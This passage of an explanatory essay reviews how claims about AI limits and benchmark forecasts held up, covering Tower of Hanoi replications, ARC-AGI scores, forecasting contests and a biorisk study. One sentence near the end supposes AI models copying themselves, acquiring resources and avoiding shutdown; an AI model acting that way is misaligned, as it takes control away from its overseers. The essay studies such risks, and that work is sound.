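Output limits can't explain the failures on smaller puzzles, since the final list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's revised explanation is that models stop early because a full answer would be too long. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (Chan, 2025) reports some support for this. In Chan's partial replication, when given puzzles of nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced an incorrect list of moves without working through them.

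In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They note that on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, models typically made their first mistake around move 40, long before reaching their token limit. Models also mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

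An independent replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), partly supported both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer had to be long, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-person boat but struggled to move four or five pairs with a three-person boat, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

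### What the collapse measured

A sudden collapse does not require a sudden loss of ability. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing N moves is pᴺ. For a model that is right 99.5% of the time, the results are:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
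| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The model is the same in every row. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that failures on long tasks come from errors in carrying out a plan rather than in finding one. They gave models both the plan and the information they needed, so the models only had to keep a running total. Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432 steps in one go and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. If every step has the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from 99% to 99.9% extends the length a model completes half of the time from about 69 steps to 693.

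A constant error rate does not explain all of the results, because it would put the first mistake at about the same point regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Chan observed that the model stopped working through the moves on larger puzzles, which may explain the difference.

By November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to a small model and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independently correct with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

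pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that to about 99%. The result shows that a system can be reliable even when its individual answers are not, but it does not show that a model could have organised the work alone, because the researchers divided the task into steps themselves.

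The original limitation also persists in newer models when they work without tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to find the next term of a hidden logical formula from the earlier terms and 32 examples. With 15 earlier terms, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in ten of ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in six. With 127, each was right in three of 100. When they could write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 50 of 50 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 49.

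Whether "The Illusion of Thinking" still holds depends on what one takes it to claim. Models without tools still fail at some long exact calculations, although the length they can manage has grown. An AI system that can run a program does not have this difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing tools would reveal nothing about a model's own reasoning, because the programs for the paper's puzzles are well known. That is a fair reason to exclude tools from their experiment, but someone deciding whether to give a job to an AI system needs to know what it can do with the tools it will have.

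### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

The ARC-AGI series of puzzles is an unusually well-dated record of what AI could not yet do. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the best scores stayed at around 34% from 2020 to early 2024, while developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold.

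*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that the benchmark remained unbeaten "as of December 5, 2024". Later that month, a preview of OpenAI's o3 performed very well on it. The paper's statement is still true because it includes a date. The breakthrough came from models that reason at length before answering, and models without this ability still did poorly in March 2026. It was therefore right to say that scale alone would not solve the benchmark, but wrong to conclude that language models would not solve it soon.

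The second version, released in March 2025, used harder puzzles of the same kind. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it that May. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The third version replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so players must discover both the rules and the goal. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley wrote in December 2025 that the best language models were "currently incapable" of reliably solving the preview games. Their program, which explored each game systematically and needed no training, solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, so the limitation did not apply to all AI systems.

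At the full launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score among the leading models, at 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, explains that this is not the share of games solved. If people need h actions to finish a level and the AI system needs a, the system gets

(h/a)²

for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. Taking twice as many actions as people earns only 25%, and later levels count for more. The claim that humans can solve every game also needs care. It means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would.

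Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the same ARC Prize results. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. An argument could no longer rely on leading models scoring below 1%, but it could still rely on their falling short of human efficiency in the standard setup. A system could score about 70% by finishing every level with 19% more actions than the human standard, or by matching people on some levels and failing others.

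Astra's two scores can both be correct because they describe different systems, and the software around a model can greatly affect its score. In the foundation's early tests, Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had built around it. On another game, it scored zero with and without the software. The foundation keeps results from specially adapted systems off its official leaderboard because they may reflect the designers' knowledge of the games.

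A high score can also mislead. The foundation suspects that developers' training data covered the first two versions heavily, because a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research from the Santa Fe Institute in which models solved similar visual puzzles through "surface-level 'shortcuts'". The private games in the third version differ from the public ones to reduce this risk. The November scores refute a claim that models cannot do well on these games, but they don't establish that models learn every new task as efficiently as people do.

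### Stating a negative result so that it stays true

Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The Apple and ARC-AGI results suggest adding the date and the setup, including any tools, output limits and surrounding software. Apple's finding might then read:

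In experiments published in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never wrote out a correct solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. It used extended reasoning, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and could not run code.

No later model can make this false, but any conclusion about later models needs a premise and an expiry condition of its own.

The author should also say whether the limit is measured or argued in principle. A measured limit needs retesting when the models or their tools change. If the limit is argued in principle, the author should define the ability and say which systems the argument covers, so that nobody mistakes it for a prediction about scores. Chan sets a higher standard for authors who call a measured limit fundamental. They should offer strong empirical trends or a theoretical result that applies to real systems, rather than a few puzzles that one year's models failed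 to solve, and explain why the limit will survive researchers' efforts to remove it.

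## Forecasts of benchmark scores, 2021 to 2026

Forecasts of benchmark scores are much easier to check than most claims about what AI cannot do, because they usually come with a date and a probability.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth benchmark tests whether a system can correctly classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset after an adversary has changed them slightly to mislead it.

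The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. For each benchmark, they gave a probability distribution for the record score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

MATH looked especially hard. The record was 6.9%, while computer science undergraduates had scored between 40% and 90%. According to Planned Obsolescence, the benchmark's creators had found that accuracy grew very slowly with model size, and thought substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress the forecasters expected: 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025.

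The first results came in a year later:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% credible interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
| CIFAR-10 robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

In one year, AI made the progress on MATH that forecasters had expected to take nearly four. If the forecast intervals had been well calibrated and the errors independent, two or more of the four results would have fallen outside their intervals only about 5% of the time. But language models set the records on both MATH and MMLU, so unexpectedly fast progress in language models could explain both misses.

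Progress on robustness, however, was slower than the forecasters expected. This worried Steinhardt, because robustness matters for safety and the other abilities were improving faster than forecast. The shortfall was under four points and within the forecast interval, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it does show that adding a fixed amount to every AI forecast would not have corrected all the errors.

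### Whether the contest's format was to blame

The forecasters had some excuses. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, shared among 60 to 70 people, so each person earned about $20 per question on average. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought wider limits might have saved his MMLU forecast but very probably not his MATH forecast.

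The forecasters were also unlucky with timing, because Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The earlier record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the same forecasters expected only 21% a year later, and Minerva would have beaten that even with the delay.

A separate forecast was also too low despite better pay, more suitable forecasters and a better interface, which makes it harder to blame the format. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH record in 2026 using software that allowed any distribution. They gave only about a 25% chance that the record would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

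### Steinhardt's own forecasts

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the record scores on MATH and MMLU for June 2023. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

For MATH, he calculated that progress at the previous pace would raise the record to about 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after an initial jump, so he guessed that progress on MATH would be 60% as fast as before, which gave 71%. A list of possible improvements to Minerva also gave a median of 71%.

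Steinhardt then estimated the chance of little progress. Researchers had published six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers specifically about mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of neither. He settled on 12%, because a slow year for one kind of paper would probably be slow for the other, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH. His final median was 73%, after a small adjustment towards the Metaculus crowd's 74%.

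The MMLU forecast used a simple calculation that anyone could have done. The record of 67.5% belonged to a model called Chinchilla. On the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the benchmark's 57, Chinchilla scored 54.9% and Minerva 75.0%. A model with the strengths of both would therefore score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

At that time, the Hypermind forecasters' median for the following June, after another year of research, was 72.5%. Developers could already have achieved a higher score by combining two existing models. Steinhardt's median was 82%.

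By June 2023, the record scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) calculated that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their distribution for the second year in a row, even though their forecasts closed a month after Steinhardt published his. AI experts in a 2022 tournament had median forecasts similar to his, while superforecasters expected lower scores.

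Two results provide little evidence about Steinhardt's calibration, and his distributions were wide. He gave an 80% chance that the MATH score would fall between 55% and 90%. Many less careful forecasters could also have predicted a score in that range. His written reasons are a better test, because they can be wrong even when the predicted score is about right.

### Which reasons were right

In 2022 Steinhardt had listed ways in which someone could improve on Minerva's MATH score, with a rough size for each. The new record came from OpenAI researchers who had trained a version of GPT-4 on mathematics. In 2023 he estimated how much each change had contributed:

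| Source of improvement | Steinhardt's guess in 2022 | His estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among many sampled answers | 8 points, up to 25 | none that counted |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5 points, up to 10 | 8 points |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 points | −1 point |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4 points, but unlikely to happen | 4 points |
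| A larger model | about 2 points, if it happened | 5 points |
| More training data in general | not on the list | 2 points |

The estimates add up to 18 of the 19 points gained. They are guesses, since OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4.

Steinhardt foresaw most of the causes but forgot two things. Developers usually train larger models on more data, which improves performance further. A new model can also be worse than the old one in some respects, and OpenAI's was trained on far less specialised mathematical text than Minerva. Steinhardt was most nearly right about better reasoning, but he expected it to come from changes in how people used a finished model, whereas the OpenAI researchers trained theirs on worked solutions. They did this only to give its answers a consistent format, but Steinhardt suspects that it also made the answers more accurate.

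He had expected the largest gain to come from choosing better among sampled answers. This improvement did happen and raised the score by about ten points, but the researchers had trained that part of the system on data that the contest's rules did not allow. Under looser rules, the record would have been close to 80%, and his forecast would have been too low instead of slightly too high. On MMLU, he correctly expected the gain to come from general scaling but somewhat underestimated it.

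### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

Record scores can only rise, so by June 2023 the original MATH forecasts for the last two rounds were already clearly too low. The Hypermind forecasters had expected 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, at least 38 and 17 points below the eventual records.

Later forecasts were much higher. In July 2022, the Metaculus median forecasts for MATH were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025, and those for MMLU were 88% and 93%. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, passing the 2024 median ten months early. Readers of Steinhardt's analysis disagreed about whether this score counted, because the contests behind MATH ban calculators. The wording of the Metaculus question did not seem to rule out calculators.

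Steinhardt does not seem to have published an evaluation of the forecasts from these last rounds. In early 2025 a leading model scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the benchmark, which suggests that the Metaculus median of 88% was also too low. But that forecast could have been at most 12 points too low, whereas Hypermind's forecast for 2022 was too low by almost 38 points. Forecasts tend to look better as a benchmark approaches saturation, even if the forecasters have not improved, because there is less room for error.

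### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI with interactive demonstrations, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered. It asked about five benchmarks:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code provided, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution.
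- SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs mentioned earlier, has 500 tasks.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has more than 360 everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them.
- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check.

The survey also covered the combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results. The last column below gives the share of respondents' 80% credible intervals that contained the true value.

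| Question | When people answered | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
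| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were far more accurate than those of 2021. Two medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Respondents who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that developers worked hard to do well on it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. On Cybench, many respondents wrongly assumed that developers would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

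The two most accurate medians are less impressive than they look. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the FrontierMath record jumped from 2% to 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this was already above the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the median before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median afterwards about ten points too high. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, reports that 138 of the 413 respondents on the leaderboard answered before o3. The overall median of 40% therefore combined one group whose median was too low with another whose median was too high. If AI Digest had closed the survey before the announcement or opened it afterwards, FrontierMath would have counted as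 a miss.

The RE-Bench result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher, so the forecast of 1.1 may have been too low. Some respondents forecast averages above 1.82, the highest that the survey's notes implied was possible. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the result are for different versions of the test.

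### Whether scores are easier to forecast than effects

Epoch AI concluded that the respondents were mostly right about benchmark scores but had a mixed record on risks and real-world effects, perhaps because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer for effects. The respondents' intervals give some support to this conclusion. On average, 81% of them contained the actual result for the benchmarks, compared with 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern. But only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and they all answered the same seven questions, so one surprising result could fall outside many people's intervals at once.

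The contrast also depends on how one measures an error. Scores cannot go above 100%, while revenue has no such limit. Converting each score into odds, the number of tasks solved for every task failed, makes the errors easier to compare. A score of 60% is odds of 1.5, and 72.6% is odds of about 2.65, so the OSWorld forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.8. The factor was 1.7 for SWE-bench Verified, 2.8 for Cybench and almost exactly 1 for FrontierMath. The revenue forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.9, about the same as OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified and better than Cybench. The forecast of public concern had the largest factor, 3.2, but it missed by only 1.4 percentage points, which would be an excellent result on a benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that many people just chose a small round number.

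Out-of-date starting figures explain part of the revenue error. AI Digest's figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. From the correct starting figure, that growth would have produced about $21.8 billion, closing 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because respondents underestimated growth, which was 4.8-fold.

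The current best score was also unclear for some benchmarks. AI Digest gave the Cybench record as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents might have started from 55%, from the 62% that another system reached in December, or from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3. The o3 score did not count under the survey's rules because o3 was allowed five attempts at each task.

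The comparison is based on very few questions. Besides revenue and public concern, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for a higher cybersecurity rating, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings. It changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. Epoch AI lists it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 appears to have met the original standard by giving real help to people with only basic training. A fourth question, on persuasion, was void because OpenAI had dropped the category.

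The three median forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the weapons question, whose resolution is disputed, the average is 0.14, so any judgment of the forecasters' accuracy depends on that one resolution.

### Who answered the survey

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and its X account. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Such respondents follow AI closely and tend to expect fast progress. They may have forecast benchmark scores well because AI progressed quickly in 2025.

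Forecasts made several months later suggest that other groups would have done worse. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, joined a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and predicted a FrontierMath record of 32% at the end of 2026. He reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that most of the panel's forecasts were lower. The AI Digest respondents had already expected 40% by the end of 2025. They were therefore an unusual group, and their accuracy does not show that people in general had become good at forecasting scores.

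Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The results therefore give little reason to prefer the earlier dates over the later ones, although the AI Futures Project notes that, taken naively, the accurate forecasts would suggest that AI is on track for human-level machines in 2030, the respondents' median date. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that human-level machines are far off, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work.

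### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January and covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its questions resolve at the end of December. One is how quickly the time horizon that METR measures has been doubling. In March, a Manifold prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, put the chance of a doubling time below 3.5 months at about 36% and below four months at 53%. The 3.6 months that METR reported in November is close to the middle of that distribution, though AI Digest will calculate the final answer with its own method.

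Other forecasts for the end of 2026 have already failed. The FrontierMath record reached 94% by September, almost three times Todd's forecast for the end of the year and close to the 97% he had expected for 2030. He gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

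Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast in January that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that by early March this already seemed clearly too low, and in November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Out-of-date starting figures were again a problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, in which experts, superforecasters and the public expected the horizon at 80% success to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. They started from a figure of 1.5 hours, but according to Todd, a model had already reached three hours in April.

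Revenue has also grown faster than expected, but this time the error looks smaller. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast for leading AI companies, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high. These forecasts come from different people and perhaps different months, so they can't show that revenue has become easier to predict than scores. But they are evidence against the rule that scores are easier to predict than revenue, which was based on one year when FrontierMath results almost exactly matched the median respondent's forecast.

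Forecasts of wider economic effects have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and in October 2026 he judged that they were right.

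## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters: the 2022 tournament and later studies

Someone who needs a forecast about AI can ask people who know the subject or people who are good at forecasting. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong track record on scored short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election or what the price of gold will be. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters and subject experts the same questions about AI and other possible threats to humanity.

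### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's main report, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, although a forum post by the institute has the two numbers reversed. Everyone estimated the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction by dates up to 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI progress.

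Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, described the four stages in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their answers in teams, with superforecasters and experts working separately. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words.

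Most forecasting contests reward accuracy, but forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 cannot be scored for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve sooner, and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) explains that the institute is testing whether people who predict others' forecasts well also make reliable long-range forecasts. In the tournament, these people gave lower estimates of every risk, but that is a reason to prefer lower estimates only if the test shows that their long-range forecasts are reliable.

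Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Both groups put the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger took this as evidence that experts do not simply exaggerate every danger.

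Several features of the tournament make its risk estimates hard to interpret. In comments on the announcement, readers pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction. One participant said they often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details of the question by then. The wording of a question may also greatly affect estimates of tiny probabilities. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds (such as one in 10,000) instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested it on them.

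### The first accuracy results

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to those outcomes. Four of them concerned AI: the results on MATH and MMLU, the record on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

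| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, as the Hypermind forecasters had done in Steinhardt's contest a year earlier. If we treat the Olympiad forecast as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Their logarithmic scores are ln 0.023 = −3.77 and ln 0.086 = −2.45. A forecast of 50% would have scored better on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of −0.69.

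The Brier scores look similar because both are close to 1, the worst possible score. The logarithmic scores differ more, by 1.32, which is the natural logarithm of 3.7, because the experts gave the result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Someone who had no prior preference between the two groups' views of AI progress should therefore favour the experts' view by 3.7 to 1 after the Olympiad.

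Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but the outcomes were not independent, because language models achieved all four. If the correlation is 0.5, the four questions provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and a rough correction reduces the ratio to about 5 to 1.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where they were less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the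 air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts on AI and on climate were mostly different people, but both may have been optimistic about technology in their own field. If so, the AI experts did better partly because AI happened to progress quickly.

### How people compared with simple rules

The participants were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

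These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Their success is little reason to predict "no change" for AI. Scores on the three AI benchmarks rose even more than participants expected, so a forecast of no progress would have been further off than theirs. Trend extrapolation's success is more relevant, because extrapolation can predict rapid growth.

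Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between types of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but none that it beat a forecast that extended the trend. Taking the median reduces errors that differ from person to person, such as one forecaster's excessive caution and another's excessive confidence, but it can't correct an error that most people share, such as expecting language models to improve slowly.

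### What accuracy implies about long-run risk

The institute had hoped to learn whether people who forecast the next few years accurately had a distinctive view of the next century, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't support the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk or the experts' higher ones.

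They do not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk either. Most of the 38 questions were unrelated to AI, and luck may explain most of the differences in participants' scores. If so, the correlation would be close to zero even if more skilled forecasters tended to hold a particular view of risk. A person can also be right about benchmark scores and wrong about whether governments would control a dangerous system.

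A follow-up study suggests that better short-run evidence would not settle the disagreement. The institute brought together 22 people, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Some put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and others at about 0.1%. According to Karger, the answer to even the most useful question that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow this gap by only about one percentage point.

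Both sides gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the other side put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, and a new capability would not necessarily narrow it. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they gave this only about a 1% chance by 2030.

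The tournament offers more guidance for arguments about what AI will be able to do in two or three years. An analyst could start from the trend, compare it with the median of many forecasts, and be wary of very low probabilities for rapid AI progress, especially from superforecasters. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

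### A conditional forecast about biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* linked AI capabilities directly to a risk. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the institute asked participants to suppose that, in early 2026, a language model matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the test to OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

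Let C be the event that a model matches the team by early 2026, and H the epidemic. The rule for combining conditional forecasts then gives

0.3% = 1.5% × P(C) + P(H|not C) × P(not C)

The last term can't be negative, so P(C) can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If the experts gave C a 10% chance, for example, the risk without C would be (0.3 − 0.15)/0.9, or about 0.17%. Once C has happened, the estimate becomes 1.5%, five times the baseline. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

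Anyone who used the 0.3% figure in 2025 was therefore relying on an assumption about AI capabilities that was already false. The estimates also depended on policy. When experts supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also supposed that AI companies protected their models against misuse and that the law required suppliers to screen customers and orders.

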